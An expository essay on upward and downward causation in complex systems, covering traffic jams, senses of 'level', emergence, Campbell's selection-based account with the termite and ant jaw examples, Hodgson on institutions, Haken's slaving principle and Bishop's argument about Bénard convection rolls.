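# Upward and downward causation across scales in complex systems

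## What levels, wholes and parts are

Upward and downward causation are two directions of influence between a system's parts and the patterns those parts form together. In upward causation, the parts and their interactions produce or determine the system's large-scale properties. In downward causation, the system's large-scale properties or organisation influence its parts. Hardly anyone doubts upward causation, but some philosophers regard downward causation as incoherent, even though many biologists and neuroscientists appeal to it in their explanations.

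A traffic jam is a simple example of both upward and downward causation. Wilensky and Resnick (1999), in *Thinking in Levels*, describe two high-school students who programmed a simulated highway. Each car sped up if it saw no car ahead and slowed down if it saw one close ahead. A jam formed and, to the students' surprise, drifted backwards while the cars drove forwards. The jam moved backwards because cars at its front pulled away into open road while cars arriving at the rear had to brake and join it. Real drivers also produce jams like this on a circular track with no bottleneck. Above a critical density of cars, a tiny fluctuation in evenly spaced traffic grows into a jam, which then travels backwards like a solitary wave.

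When two levels are compared, the finer is the micro level and the coarser is the macro level. In the example, the cars, with their speeds and gaps, are micro, and the jam, with its length and backward drift, is macro. The upward influence is the drivers' braking, which makes the jam. A driver who reaches the tail of the jam has to stop, and it is natural to say that the jam stopped her. When Wilensky and Resnick showed the program to two visiting computer scientists, one suggested that Los Angeles has so many freeway accidents because jams move backwards while cars rush forwards. The other replied that cars crash into other cars, not into jams, and the two spent half an hour sorting it out. Their puzzle is a small case of the dispute over downward causation, because it depends on whether the jam does anything to a driver that the car in front does not already do.

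### Three senses of "level"

A level is a set of entities or variables at one grain of composition or description, such as molecules, cells or colonies. The word has more than one meaning, and the philosopher Craver argues in *Levels* that several puzzles about causation between levels come from switching between these meanings.

In the compositional sense, things at the lower level are parts of a thing at the higher level. A neuron in the hippocampus, a brain region that helps an animal map its surroundings, is at a lower level than that hippocampus. It is not at a lower level than a kidney, because it is not part of one. Compositional levels are therefore local and do not divide all of nature into layers. Craver adds that a part has to contribute to what the whole does, so a pool player's hair, though part of the player, is not part of the team's victory. The traffic jam fits this sense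 awkwardly, since cars keep entering and leaving it. Levy and Wilensky say that, in an important sense, a jam does not consist of cars at all and is a wave in their density. On that view, the cars are parts of the traffic on the road, and the jam is a pattern in that traffic.

Levels in the sense of scale differ in size or duration. Causation across scales is not puzzling in principle. Craver and Bechtel (2007) point out in *Top-down causation without top-down causes* that a five-millimetre louse can attach itself to a thirteen-metre whale, and that viruses infect elephants. The dispute about scale is empirical. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt conjectured in 1976 that regular, predictable behaviour clusters at particular sizes, with less of it in between. Craver reports that nobody has tested this, and notes that gravity acts on both planets and the tiny stones of the inner ear.

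Levels that differ in grain are more and less detailed descriptions of the same thing, and neither description is part of the other. For example, a list of every molecule's velocity is a fine-grained description of a gas, and the gas's temperature is a coarse-grained one.

Composition and grain are easy to confuse, but different objections to downward causation depend on each. All the parts and their arrangement together determine the state of the whole, but a single part does not. For example, one kidney can go on working as before while the body's fluid balance changes. The objection that a whole would have to act in a circle depends on composition, because it concerns a whole and one of its parts. The objection that macro causes are redundant depends on grain, because it concerns a coarse and a fine description of the same system. The question of whether coarse descriptions sometimes predict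 better also depends on grain.

In everyday talk, "level" often means rank, as with a general and a sergeant. Wilensky and Resnick call this the organisation-chart view. The sergeant is not part of the general, so an order passing down the ranks is ordinary causation between two people and doesn't show how wholes and parts affect each other.

### Fine and coarse descriptions

The remaining terms build on the state space, the set of all complete states a system could be in. For a hundred cars in a single lane, a state is a list of two hundred numbers, a position and a speed for each car, and the state space contains every such list.

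A coarse-graining is a mapping that groups many micro states into one macro state and discards the differences among them. In *What is emergence, after all?*, Rizi (2025) gives the example of four neighbouring magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, which a majority vote replaces with a single "block" spin. If ties count as down, five of the sixteen possible arrangements give an upward block and eleven a downward one, so nobody can recover the arrangement from the block alone. Temperature comes from a similar mapping, which averages the kinetic energy of all the particles in a gas. Rizi puts the relative fluctuation of that average at about 1/√*N* for *N* particles. This is about ten per cent for a hundred particles but one part in ten billion for 10²⁰, which is why temperature is well defined for a cupful of gas but not for a handful of molecules.

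Supervenience means that the macro state cannot differ unless the micro state differs. For example, the block spin cannot turn from up to down unless at least one of its four spins turns. The reverse does not hold, since one spin can turn without changing the majority. Any coarse-graining guarantees supervenience because it maps each micro state to exactly one macro state. We can therefore infer little about causation from supervenience alone.

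A constraint is a condition that removes some of the states or motions that a part's own laws would allow. For example, a car's engine would allow it to overtake, but a single-lane road prevents this, so the cars on it cannot change their order. In *Downward Determination*, El-Hani and Queiroz (2005) describe the idea in terms of sets, with the organisation of the system limiting its components to a subset of the behaviours they could show.

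"Emergence" is the least settled of these terms. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its individual parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. This definition is easy to meet. Craver observes that two toothpicks laid crosswise can work as a lever, which neither can do alone, and calls this kind of emergence banal.

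Philosophers therefore distinguish two more demanding notions of emergence. As the philosopher Mark Bedau defines it, a pattern is weakly emergent if it follows from the micro rules but one can derive it only by working through them step by step. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, one generally has to run the game to find out what happens to a complicated starting pattern. A property is strongly emergent if it has causal powers that the parts and their interactions do not supply. Life would be strongly emergent if being alive made a cell's molecules move in ways that did not follow from any law about molecules, however complete.

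Rizi holds that scientists almost always mean the weak notion, and that invoking the strong one abandons scientific method. The first claim is plausible, though Rizi supports it with worked cases, such as magnetism and herd immunity, rather than a survey of what authors mean. The second seems too quick, because experiments could reveal whether molecules in cells depart from the laws that hold elsewhere. The better reason to doubt strong emergence is that none has shown that they do. Craver and Bechtel point out that the problem of downward causation arises even if every macro property can be fully explained in terms of parts. The jam can be explained this way, and the two computer scientists still disagreed about it.

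### Determination that takes no time

Much of what is called upward causation is a relation that philosophers call constitution, in which the organised parts make up the whole, or make up its having some property. Constitution holds at a single moment and transmits nothing, whereas causes, on most accounts, come before their effects and are distinct from them. According to a story that Craver retells, an early edition of the *Betty Crocker Cookbook* explained that microwaves excite the molecules in soup, which then rub together and heat the soup by friction. This explanation wrongly treats the heat as a further product of the motion. The soup's temperature is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so once they are moving faster, the soup is already hotter.

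The jam involves both relations. If drivers braking at 8:00 cause a jam at 8:05, the effect takes five minutes to appear. The positions of the cars at 8:05 also determine where the jam is at that moment, with no delay. "Upward causation" can refer to either relation, so anyone who uses the phrase should say which they mean.

According to Craver, it sounds natural to say that parts cause what the whole does because one word often names both a process and its result. "Long-term potentiation", for example, can mean either the process that strengthens a connection between two neurons after a burst of stimulation or the lasting strengthening that results. Partway through the process, certain receptors open. Their opening causes the strengthened connection, but it does not cause the process, because it is one stage of that process.

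Craver and Bechtel conclude that causation always runs within a level and that constitution connects one level with another, though they concede that their arguments are not decisive. Bechtel (2016), in *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, admits that the earlier account did not specify well enough when a set of entities makes up a higher-level mechanism. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025) finds that a newer theory of constitution turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation, and so loses the distinction it was supposed to protect. The difference between constituting and causing is clear enough for soup, but philosophers still lack an agreed test that separates them in a working brain.

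### When a whole acts on its own parts

When a stone breaks a window, it also breaks chemical bonds in the glass. This is an ordinary case of macro-causation with micro consequences. Supervenience implies such consequences, since the window cannot go from whole to broken unless something changes among its molecules. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim generalised this into the principle that bringing about any macro property requires bringing about the micro conditions on which it rests.

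The stone is not part of the window, however, and several popular illustrations of downward causation also show one object acting on a separate one. McKenzie describes a piston that slowly compresses a gas and so raises the average energy of its molecules. Rizi compares higher-level structures to the walls of a container, which shape the motion of the particles inside. Pistons and walls are not made of the gas they confine, so these examples illustrate constraint well but do not address the disputed case, in which a whole acts on its own parts.

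The disputed case is what Kim called reflexive downward causation, in which a whole affects its own parts. El-Hani and Queiroz set out Kim's two versions, both of which start with a whole *W* that has a macro property *M* at time *t* in virtue of the properties of its parts and the relations among them. In the synchronic version, *W*'s having *M* at *t* causes one of those parts to have some property, also at *t*. In the diachronic version, it causes the part to have that property a little later, at *t* + Δ*t*.

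If the whole is the traffic on a ring road, the synchronic claim would be that a jam at the bridge at 8:05 makes a certain car there stand still at 8:05. This claim is charged with circularity because the car's standing still is part of what it is for there to be a jam at the bridge. The diachronic claim, that the jam at 8:05 keeps the car standing at 8:06, avoids this circularity but faces a rival explanation. The positions and speeds of all the cars at 8:05, together with the rules they follow, seem to account for the traffic at 8:06 without any mention of a jam. It also matters whether the whole is the traffic or the jam, because a car still approaching the jam is part of the traffic but not yet part of the jam. When the jam slows that car, it acts on something outside itself, much as a stone does when it breaks a window.

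### The idea before 1974

The idea of downward causation is older than its name, which the psychologist Donald Campbell supplied in 1974. In *Emergent Evolution* (1923), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan argued that evolution occasionally produces a new "kind of relatedness" among existing things, with life as the leading example. The older physical and chemical relations still hold, but physical events in a living thing take a course "different from what it would have been if life had been absent". This can mean that organisation puts molecules into situations they would not otherwise meet, which nobody denies, or that molecules in those situations obey different laws, which is strong emergence. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who came to believe in 1964 that mental powers control the activity of nerve cells, later illustrated the idea with a wheel rolling downhill, which carries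 its atoms along whatever each would have done alone, and an eddy in a stream, which carries drops of water round. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the most developed account in *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968). The laws of physics and chemistry leave a machine's shape open, and the shape, which Polanyi called a boundary condition, harnesses those laws without breaking them. A machine is therefore under "dual control", by the laws of its materials and by the principle of its design, and Polanyi held that organisms are too. He recognised that having a shape the laws leave open is not enough, since test tubes and landscapes also have one, and he denied that landscapes are under dual control.

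These forerunners left three questions open, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is how, step by step, a system's organisation affects its parts. The second is whether this influence is causation, or whether it is constitution or some other kind of determination mislabelled as causation. The third is whether predicting what a system will do requires a description of the whole, or whether a complete account of the parts would always be enough.

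## Campbell's account of selection from a higher level

Donald Campbell used natural selection to explain how a whole affects its parts. If termite colonies with one kind of organisation leave more descendants than colonies with another, the genes and proteins that build the successful kind become more common. Campbell presented the idea in September 1972 at a conference on reduction in biology in Bellagio, Italy. He published it as *Downward Causation in Hierarchically Organized Biological Systems* in the conference volume, Ayala and Dobzhansky's *Studies in the philosophy of biology* (1974).

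### Campbell's four principles

Campbell counted himself among the reductionists at the conference, and in a lecture three years later, *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution* (1975), he again called his general outlook reductionistic. He rejected only what he called "microparticulate reductionism". He held that biology, psychology and sociology have laws that are compatible with physics and chemistry but that nobody could derive from them.

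*Evolutionary Epistemology of Donald T Campbell* (Reddy, 2011) reproduces the chapter's four principles. Two of them restate reductionism. One is that everything that happens at a higher level obeys the laws of the lower levels, so no muscle can create energy. The other is that whatever a higher level achieves requires particular lower-level mechanisms, and an explanation is incomplete until it specifies them.

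Campbell added principles of emergence and downward causation to these. According to the principle of emergence, evolution's "meandering exploration of segments of the universe" encounters laws that physics and inorganic chemistry do not describe, and that no improved physics will describe either. These laws act as selective systems, so they help determine which variants survive. The principle of downward causation applies when selection works through the survival or death of larger units, such as whole organisms. The laws that govern which units survive then "determine in part the distribution of lower-level events and substances".

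The words "in part" and "distribution" make this a fairly modest claim about which substances are present and how common they are, and it allows for other causes. Campbell then paraphrased it in terms that sound much bolder, writing that all lower-level processes are "restrained by and act in conformity to the laws of the higher levels". Read alone, that sentence suggests that a second set of laws governs molecules in addition to the chemical ones, but nothing in Campbell's examples requires this.

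### The jaws of a worker

Campbell's main example is the jaw of a worker termite or ant, which gnaws wood or picks up seeds. The jaw is a lever that turns on a hinge. If a muscle pulls with force *F* at a distance *a* from the hinge, and the jaw meets the food at a distance *b*, the force on the food is *F* × *a*/*b*. Attaching the muscle twice as far from the hinge doubles the force of the bite, but the tip of the jaw moves about half as far for the same shortening of the muscle. Campbell thought that a modern engineer, given the same materials, could make little if any improvement on the real design.

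Selection can produce such a design without an engineer. Jaws vary a little within a population, partly because differences in the animals' DNA lead to slightly different proteins in muscle and shell. Because of the law of levers, some of these jaws bite harder for the same effort. Animals with these jaws are better fed and leave more offspring on average, and the offspring inherit their DNA. A larger share of the next generation therefore carries that DNA and makes those proteins.

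A small advantage can make a rare variant common if it lasts. Suppose that animals with a certain variant leave five per cent more offspring than the rest, and that offspring always resemble their parents. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by five per cent each generation, so a variant that starts in one animal in a thousand reaches half the population after about 140 generations. Chemistry accounts for the movement of every molecule throughout this process.

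Most worker termites and ants do not breed, so selection usually cannot act on their jaws through their own offspring. Campbell allowed for this by including the workers' solitary ancestors, whose reproduction depended on how well they could bite. In a colony, a worker's jaw affects later generations because the worker helps to feed the relatives that breed.

Martínez and Moya (2011), in *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation*, trace the example over time. Within one generation, the immediate causation runs upward, from DNA to protein to jaw. Some of the resulting animals then survive and breed while others do not, which changes the DNA the next generation starts with. Any downward influence is therefore visible only over two or more generations. They add that this influence consists of the same growing, feeding, dying and breeding, viewed over a longer period, and is not a separate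 kind of causal action.

The example also suggests why Campbell put "downward causation" in quotation marks, both in the chapter's title and in later writings. The law of levers affects how many copies of a protein later animals contain by influencing which earlier animals lived to breed, not by acting on the protein as one billiard ball acts on another. The law also doesn't select anything on its own. Campbell pointed out that a useless mutant jaw obeys the law of levers just as a good one does, and the difference matters only because the animal has to eat.

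### The jaws of a soldier

The worker's jaw is a weak example of a trait shaped by laws outside physics, because the law of levers belongs to physics. Campbell's other example, the soldier caste, is better. In many species whose members differ sharply in form, soldiers have huge, many-pronged pincers for piercing enemy ants and termites. These pincers are so specialised that soldiers cannot feed themselves and workers have to feed them. A solitary animal with such jaws would starve. An explanation of why the jaws exist therefore has to mention the colony's division of labour, and Campbell concluded that such an explanation requires laws of sociology.

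In this case selection acts on colonies. Soldiers leave no offspring, so they cannot pass on their pincers themselves. A colony with effective soldiers is more likely to survive attacks. Its breeding members then found new colonies, which inherit the DNA that lets some of the young grow into soldiers.

This works only if competition inside the colony is weak. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, describes how that could have come about. Each sterile worker would gain genetically from becoming fertile, but she also gains from keeping her sisters sterile, which she does by passing them a fertility-inhibiting pheromone from the queen and eating any male eggs they lay. Once this policing had made sterility dependable, individuals had almost stopped competing genetically, so selection between colonies could dominate and the worker and soldier castes could develop.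 Higher-level selection therefore needs special conditions, and not every organised group undergoes it. In the insects, the parts helped to create those conditions.

Campbell noted in 1975 that complex urban societies with a division of labour had arisen independently about half a dozen times among humans, and that something similar had arisen twelve times among the social insects. He took this as evidence that general laws of social organisation exist, though he admitted that social scientists did not yet fully understand them. So many independent origins are good evidence that dividing labour is advantageous under a wide range of conditions. They are much weaker evidence that no future physics could describe why, since efficient levers have also evolved in many unrelated animals and physics describes levers very well.

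### What selection explains about a single molecule

A living soldier's DNA and the chemistry of its cells explain how a particular protein molecule in its jaw was built and why it is located there. Selection among earlier colonies explains why proteins of that type are common in soldiers. These are different questions, and answering one may not answer the other.

Martínez and Moya trace a long argument among philosophers of biology over this difference. Elliott Sober compared selection to a rule for admitting children to a classroom. If the school admits only children who read at third-grade level, the rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level but not how any of them learned to read. On Sober's view, selection likewise explains how common a trait is in a population but not why a particular individual has it. If that is right, Campbell's principle applies to populations of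 molecules but not to individual molecules.

Karen Neander replied that selection also affects which variants arise, because each round starts from the results of the last. Martínez and Moya adapt her illustration, in which someone spins a box until eight numbered balls have dropped into eight matching holes. If each ball had an independent one-in-ten chance of dropping in on each spin, all eight would drop in together about once in a hundred million spins. If each ball stayed in its hole once it dropped in, filling all eight holes would take about 26 spins on average. Something similar can happen with genes. Suppose a gene G3 arises easily by mutation from G2 but hardly ever from G1. By making G2 common, selection makes G3 more likely to appear.

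Martínez and Moya accept Sober's point about frequencies but agree with Neander that selection is creative, and they attribute that creativity to downward causation. Neander's argument has some force, since a particular soldier might never have had its jaw protein if selection among its ancestors had gone differently. That causal dependence is real, but it runs entirely through ancestry. A mutation from G2 to G3 happens by the same chemistry whether G2 is rare or common.

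### Whose parts does the colony affect?

When a colony survived an attack a thousand generations ago, its organisation affected the jaws of its descendants today, much as a builder's success with one house affects which bricks go into the next. Here one whole affects the parts of later wholes, whereas the disputed case is a whole acting on its own parts. Campbell himself stressed the delay in his 1975 lecture, where he called the wisdom that evolution produces "wisdom about past worlds", which may be useless or harmful if the world has since changed.

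Treating the whole lineage of colonies as the system, so that its parts include the jaws of every generation, does not close the gap. The lineage lasts long enough to have a causal history, but individual colonies survived or died and divided their labour, so they were the causes rather than the lineage. Campbell's account avoids the charge of circularity because the cause comes well before the effect, but this also means that it does not show a whole acting on itself.

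Campbell's best defence is that a complete explanation in biology has to cover how something is possible, whether it is present, and how common it is. A speaker in Counterbalance's *Downward Causation* says, for example, that a biochemical account of the termite's jaw is necessary but only partial. It explains how the termite's DNA builds the jaw, but not why the termite has that DNA.

In a 1990 essay that Reddy quotes, Campbell supported this with evidence about mutations. In fifty years of research on fruit flies, geneticists had found many more harmful mutations than beneficial ones. Harmful and normal genes both obey the laws of physics, so Campbell concluded that these laws "do not choose between them". Normal genes are nevertheless far more common, because flies that carry the harmful ones leave fewer offspring. Cave fish show what happens when selection lapses. In the dark, sight no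 longer helps a fish survive, so mutations that damage the eyes accumulate and the population goes blind. This case is more telling because it comes close to an experiment. The chemistry of mutation is the same inside the cave as outside, but inside the cave sight no longer makes a difference to the life of the whole animal.

The laws of physics alone do not determine which of the two genes spreads, but a reductionist can reply that they never determine an outcome without starting conditions. Calculating a planet's position, for example, also requires a starting position and velocity. A record of every molecule in every fish, every predator and the cave itself would, together with the laws, account for how common each gene became. Campbell therefore showed that an account confined to the molecules inside one animal is incomplete, but he did not show that a micro account of the whole population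 and its surroundings would be. As a reductionist, he did not need to. Such a record would not make plain, however, that a quite different protein would have spread just as well if it had given the animal an equally good jaw.

Philosophers still disagree about whether that justifies the word "causation". Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha, who asked in 2006 whether higher-level selection that affects lower-level phenomena amounts to downward causation, a notion that some philosophers distrust. Umerez also quotes Vicente, who argued in 2013 that functional properties have causal powers of their own in selection processes. A strong bite is such a property, since many different structures could provide it. The argument is persuasive about what a good explanation should mention, but less so about causal powers, because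 a particular physical jaw did the biting on every occasion.

Campbell's account also depends on a selective system that stays much the same for many generations. He wrote in 1975 that adaptive evolution works best when the evolving organisation is only a small part of its environment. He doubted that nations were still evolving adaptively, because there are so few, and each is such a large part of the others' environment that any change in one may alter what counts as success for the rest. Hazelwood (2023) raises a related problem in *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, arguing that one cannot consistently treat natural selection as an emergent causal process and also hold that organisms and environments shape each other.

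### From selection to "two-way causation"

Campbell kept selection central to the idea in 1990, when he described the prevalence of normal genes as "macrolevel determination of the distribution of microlevel events and entities". He later wrote a contribution with the philosopher Mark Bickhard to Andersen, Emmeche and colleagues' *Downward Causation* (2000), which was published after his death in 1996. According to Reddy, their contribution argued that emergent things have causal properties. This claim covers emergent things in general, whereas the 1974 principle applied only where natural selection operates.

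Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, also widened the idea of selection beyond the familiar cases in which a system comes to fit its environment. They looked for variation and selective retention within processes such as self-organisation and autocatalysis, in which chemicals speed up their own production. If selection can take place inside a system that persists, the same whole could be present both when selection happens and when its parts change. That would remove the generation gap in the termite example, but we would still need to explain what inside the system does the selecting.

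The systems theorist Francis Heylighen changed Campbell's account in a different way in his 1995 Principia Cybernetica Web entry, *Downward Causation*. The entry presents Campbell's bold paraphrase as the original formulation and omits the preceding sentence about natural selection. Heylighen then defines "two way causation", in which the parts and the whole constrain each other to some degree. His main illustration is a snow crystal, whose shape limits where its molecules can be.

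Some of Heylighen's examples still involve selection. He notes that no physical law determines which amino acid each triplet of DNA bases stands for, and that evolution happened to settle on one code. But selection is no longer part of the definition. Campbell's principle described how common certain molecules become across a population over generations, while Heylighen's describes limits on the parts of a single system, with no mention of how long those limits take to arise. The new definition covers crystals and other things that do not reproduce, which Campbell's could not, but it lacks the step-by-step mechanism that made Campbell's claim easy to check.

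The broader version has since become associated with Campbell. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Downward causation (or macrocausation)* credits him with a concept meant to combat radical reductionism, defines it in nearly the same words as Heylighen, and does not mention selection. Nothing in the entry suggests that Campbell called himself a reductionist. Selection did remain in the wider literature, where the cosmologist George Ellis later listed it as one of several kinds of downward causation.

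### Institutions and habits

Campbell thought that social customs also evolve by variation, selection and retention. Groups conquer or convert one another, or copy neighbours who seem to prosper, so a custom can spread even if nobody dies for lack of it. He added that people can pass on a useful custom for centuries without understanding why it helps them.

In works published from 2002 to 2006, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson applied downward causation to social institutions, but with a different mechanism, which he called "reconstitutive downward causation". An institution gives people incentives and limits what they can do. They get used to behaving in the way it encourages, and may come to prefer behaving that way. For example, someone who moves to a country where traffic keeps to the left has to think about it at every junction at first, but finds it natural after some months. Hodgson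 concluded that economists should not generally take people's preferences as given.

This is in one respect a better candidate for a whole acting on its parts than the termite's jaw, because the person whose habits change belongs to the institution throughout, and the change takes place within one lifetime. But it is hard to say what the institution does beyond what other people do. The philosopher Mario Bunge had written that "there is no action of the whole on its parts", only the action of some components on others. The newcomer learns to keep left from particular things at particular moments, such as road signs, oncoming cars and a passenger's alarm. Hodgson replied that the way people act on one another partly reflects the structure they belong to. He also accepted a condition he named "Sperry's Rule", after Roger Sperry, which states that higher-level phenomena do not disrupt the causal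 relations among the lower-level components, and so rules out a mysterious social force steering the driver.

After accepting that condition, Hodgson came to doubt his own term. In his 2011 note *Downward Causation*, he explains that a friend, the philosopher Achim Stephan, had questioned the word "causation" in 2007. Menno Hulswit had also argued that the literature on downward causation is really about explanation and determination. Hodgson thought this went too far, because the dispute is also about how levels are related in the world. He was more impressed by Craver and Bechtel's view that causation occurs only within a level. When he looked back at his own examples, he found that he had never relied on direct causation from one level to another.

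Hodgson now writes of "reconstitutive downward effects", which exist when a system creates or repeats conditions that "can be related to" changes in the character of its elements. That wording is too loose, since a correlation would satisfy it, and Hodgson clearly means that the conditions bring about the changes. He still holds that institutions change people's habits and preferences, and has withdrawn only the suggestion that they do so by a direct causal link from one level to another.

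## How constraints and collective patterns limit the parts

Selection affects which parts later generations will have, whereas a constraint limits what existing parts can do. Ten cars that can overtake freely can line up in 3,628,800 different orders, but on a single-lane road they can only keep the order they entered in. In the disputed kind of downward causation, the constraint would have to come from a pattern that the parts themselves form, rather than from something separate like the road.

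### A snow crystal and its attractors

Francis Heylighen's entry for Principia Cybernetica Web uses the snow crystal as an example of a collective pattern that limits its parts. The forces between water molecules give every snow crystal sixfold symmetry but don't determine the rest of its shape, which can differ from crystal to crystal. Once a crystal has taken shape, its molecules can occupy only the positions that shape allows.

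Heylighen explains this with attractors. An attractor is a region of the state space that a system can enter but not leave. For example, a marble in a bowl loses speed to friction and comes to rest at the bottom, wherever it started. A surface with two hollows has two attractors, and a slight nudge can send a marble balanced on the ridge between them into either one. In Heylighen's account, the laws that molecules follow determine which attractors exist, and chance disturbances determine which one the system reaches. The attractor then limits how the molecules can move.

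Heylighen writes that the molecules do not determine the shape of the complete snow crystal. The laws of molecular attraction alone do not determine it, but they might when combined with the state of every molecule in the crystal and the surrounding air. The snow crystal is also an awkward example of an attractor, because it keeps growing and changing as it falls through air of varying temperature and humidity.

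An ice crystal's shape affects where new molecules settle. Its corners stick out into damper air, so they collect more water vapour than the flat faces and grow faster, which makes them stick out further and become branches. Each arriving molecule responds only to the vapour and ice next to it, but those local conditions depend partly on the shape of the whole crystal.

Heylighen also applies the idea to units of measurement. The choice of the metre over some other length is physically arbitrary, but once a society has adopted it, everyone is supposed to use it. This constraint is looser, since people can still measure in feet if they put up with the inconvenience.

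### Haken's slaving principle

The German physicist Hermann Haken expressed the idea mathematically in synergetics, a general theory of how systems with many parts organise themselves. His standard examples were lasers and heated fluids, and others have since applied the theory to brains, societies and humour.

Synergetics describes a system by its modes, which are system-wide patterns of motion, like the different ways a guitar string can vibrate. While the control parameter, an outside setting such as the amount of heating, is below a critical value, every mode dies away after a disturbance. When it reaches that value, one or a few modes start to grow slowly. The sizes of these slow modes are the order parameters, macro variables that summarise how far the parts act together. The other modes still die away quickly when left alone, and they adjust almost at once to the slow ones. Haken described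 this as the order parameters "enslaving" the other modes.

Two variables are enough to show how this works. Let *q* be the size of a slow mode and *s* the size of a fast one:

d*q*/d*t* = *aq* − *qs*

d*s*/d*t* = −*bs* + *q*²

The slow mode, *q*, grows at the rate *a*, less whatever the fast mode, *s*, subtracts. The fast mode decays at the rate *b* but gains from *q*². Suppose that *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 10. In 0.1 units of time, *s* on its own would fall to about a third of its size, while *q* on its own would grow by only about one per cent. We can therefore treat *q* as constant while *s* adjusts. The fast mode settles where its losses equal its gains, at *bs* = *q*², so *s* = *q*²/*b*. As *q* slowly changes, *s* follows it, staying within about two per cent of this value.

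Putting *q*²/*b* in place of *s* in the first equation leaves an equation with only one variable:

d*q*/d*t* = *aq* − *q*³/*b*

Growth stops when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens at *q* = 0 or when *q*² = *ab*. With these numbers, *ab* is 1, so *q* can settle at 1 or −1, and *s* is 0.1 in both cases. The state *q* = 0 is unstable. If *q* starts even slightly above zero, it ends at 1, and if it starts slightly below zero, it ends at −1. If *a* were negative, both modes would decay to zero, which would be the only attractor.

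The separation of time scales is used only to assume that *s* = *q*²/*b* holds at every moment, not just when the system is at rest. The resting points do not depend on this assumption, because setting both rates of change to zero in the original equations gives *s* = *a* and *q*² = *ab* for any positive *a* and *b*. The separation reduces the number of variables needed to follow the system along its path from two to one.

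This fails if the two modes are about equally fast. If *a* and *b* are both 1, and *q* starts at 0.1 and *s* at zero, the one-variable equation predicts that *q* will rise smoothly to 1 and stop. In the full system, *s* lags behind and is only about 0.4 when *q* first reaches 1, so *q* overshoots to nearly 1.3 and then oscillates around 1 with shrinking swings. The value of *q* alone is then not enough to predict what it will do next, because *q* may be rising or falling when it passes 1. Such oscillations occur whenever *b* is less than eight times *a*.

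At the critical point, *a* passes through zero from negative to positive, so near that point it must be small compared with *b*. Further away, this separation is not guaranteed.

In these equations, *q* and *s* affect each other, although the term "slaving" suggests a one-sided relation. The growth of *q* increases *s*, and *q* stops growing exactly when *s* reaches *a*. Haken called this "circular causality". Both *q* and *s* are sizes of patterns that extend across the whole system, and neither belongs to a single molecule, so this is not yet a relation between a whole and its parts. To establish downward causation, we also have to ask how these patterns affect the parts.

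### Rolls in a heated fluid

The best-known case is a thin layer of fluid between two horizontal plates, with the lower plate warmer than the upper one. The warm fluid is lighter than the cold fluid above it, so it tends to rise. If the temperature difference is small, a rising blob of warm fluid loses its heat and speed to the surrounding fluid before it gets far. Heat then passes upwards by conduction while the fluid as a whole stays still. Above a critical temperature difference, buoyancy overcomes these losses, and the fluid organises itself into parallel rolls called Bénard cells, each turning the opposite way to its neighbours.

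The critical difference depends on the fluid and the depth of the layer. *An Overview of Emergent Order in Far-from-Equilibrium Driven Systems* gives the quantity that matters, the Rayleigh number:

Ra = *gβ*Δ*Tl*³/(*να*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *β* is how much the fluid expands when warmed, Δ*T* is the temperature difference and *l* is the depth. The viscosity *ν* and the rate *α* at which heat spreads through the fluid both resist convection. Rolls appear when Ra exceeds 1,708, provided the fluid cannot slip along the plates. For water at room temperature in a layer five millimetres deep, this requires a temperature difference of about one degree. Because the depth is cubed, a layer half as deep needs a difference about eight times as large.

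Haken's two equations are a rough model of what happens just above the threshold. The order parameter *q* is the speed of the rolls, and its sign gives the direction they turn. The temperature difference is the control parameter, and it makes *a* negative below the threshold and positive above it. The rolls carry warm fluid up and cold fluid down, which partly evens out the temperature difference inside the layer. We can take *s* to measure how much they even it out. It grows with *q*² because the rolls mix the fluid equally well in either direction. It also weakens the buoyancy that drives the rolls, which slows their growth until they settle at a steady speed.

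A small volume of fluid, or fluid element, stays roughly where it is below the threshold. Above the threshold, it rises on the warm side of a roll, crosses under the top plate, sinks on the cool side and returns along the bottom. An element halfway up may be rising or sinking, depending on which way its roll turns, and a tiny disturbance may have set that direction when the rolls were forming. *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances* describes the order parameters as constraining the paths of the parts that generate them.

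### Bishop's argument that the rolls are constraints

The philosopher of physics Robert Bishop argued in 2008 that these rolls are a case of downward causation in ordinary physics. According to *Downward Causation in Fluids?* (2008), a blog post that quotes his argument, Bishop holds that the fluid elements are necessary for the rolls but do not by themselves determine how the rolls behave, or even how the elements move. He writes that "the large-scale structure supplies a governing influence" that constrains the elements.

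In Bishop's view, constraints such as the walls, the heat supply, gravity and the conservation laws act on the fluid before any rolls appear. The rolls form under these constraints and then become new, internal ones. They rule out some states, such as the layer staying still and uniform, and make others possible, such as an element of fluid travelling in a circle.

Bishop (2022) generalizes this as contextual emergence, in which the lower level provides some of the necessary conditions for what happens at the higher level but no sufficient ones. In one of Bishop's examples, the laws of particle physics allow convection, but convection also requires a particular fluid in a particular space, gravity and a temperature difference. In another, atoms can produce a cascade in which each photon triggers the release of another, but in a laser, someone has to put the atoms into the right excited states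 and trap the light in a suitable cavity for this to happen.

The claim that the fluid elements are not sufficient could mean two things. The first is that there would be no rolls without plates, heating and gravity. This is true and undisputed, but none of those conditions consists of rolls. The second is that even with those conditions in place, the states of the elements and their effects on one another leave their motion partly undetermined, and the rolls determine the rest. Only the second claim gives the rolls a causal role of their own, and the standard model of convection counts against it, because in that model the state of the fluid at one moment and the conditions at its edges determine what it does next. Bishop avoids this conclusion by denying that the micro level is causally closed, but convection alone does not support that denial.

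Mike Wiest, a commenter in the philosophy blog discussion *Examples of downward causation?*, made a related objection. The convection equations are differential equations, so what happens at a point depends only on conditions in its immediate neighbourhood. The walls push on the fluid only where they touch it, and even gravity affects a fluid element through the field strength at its position.

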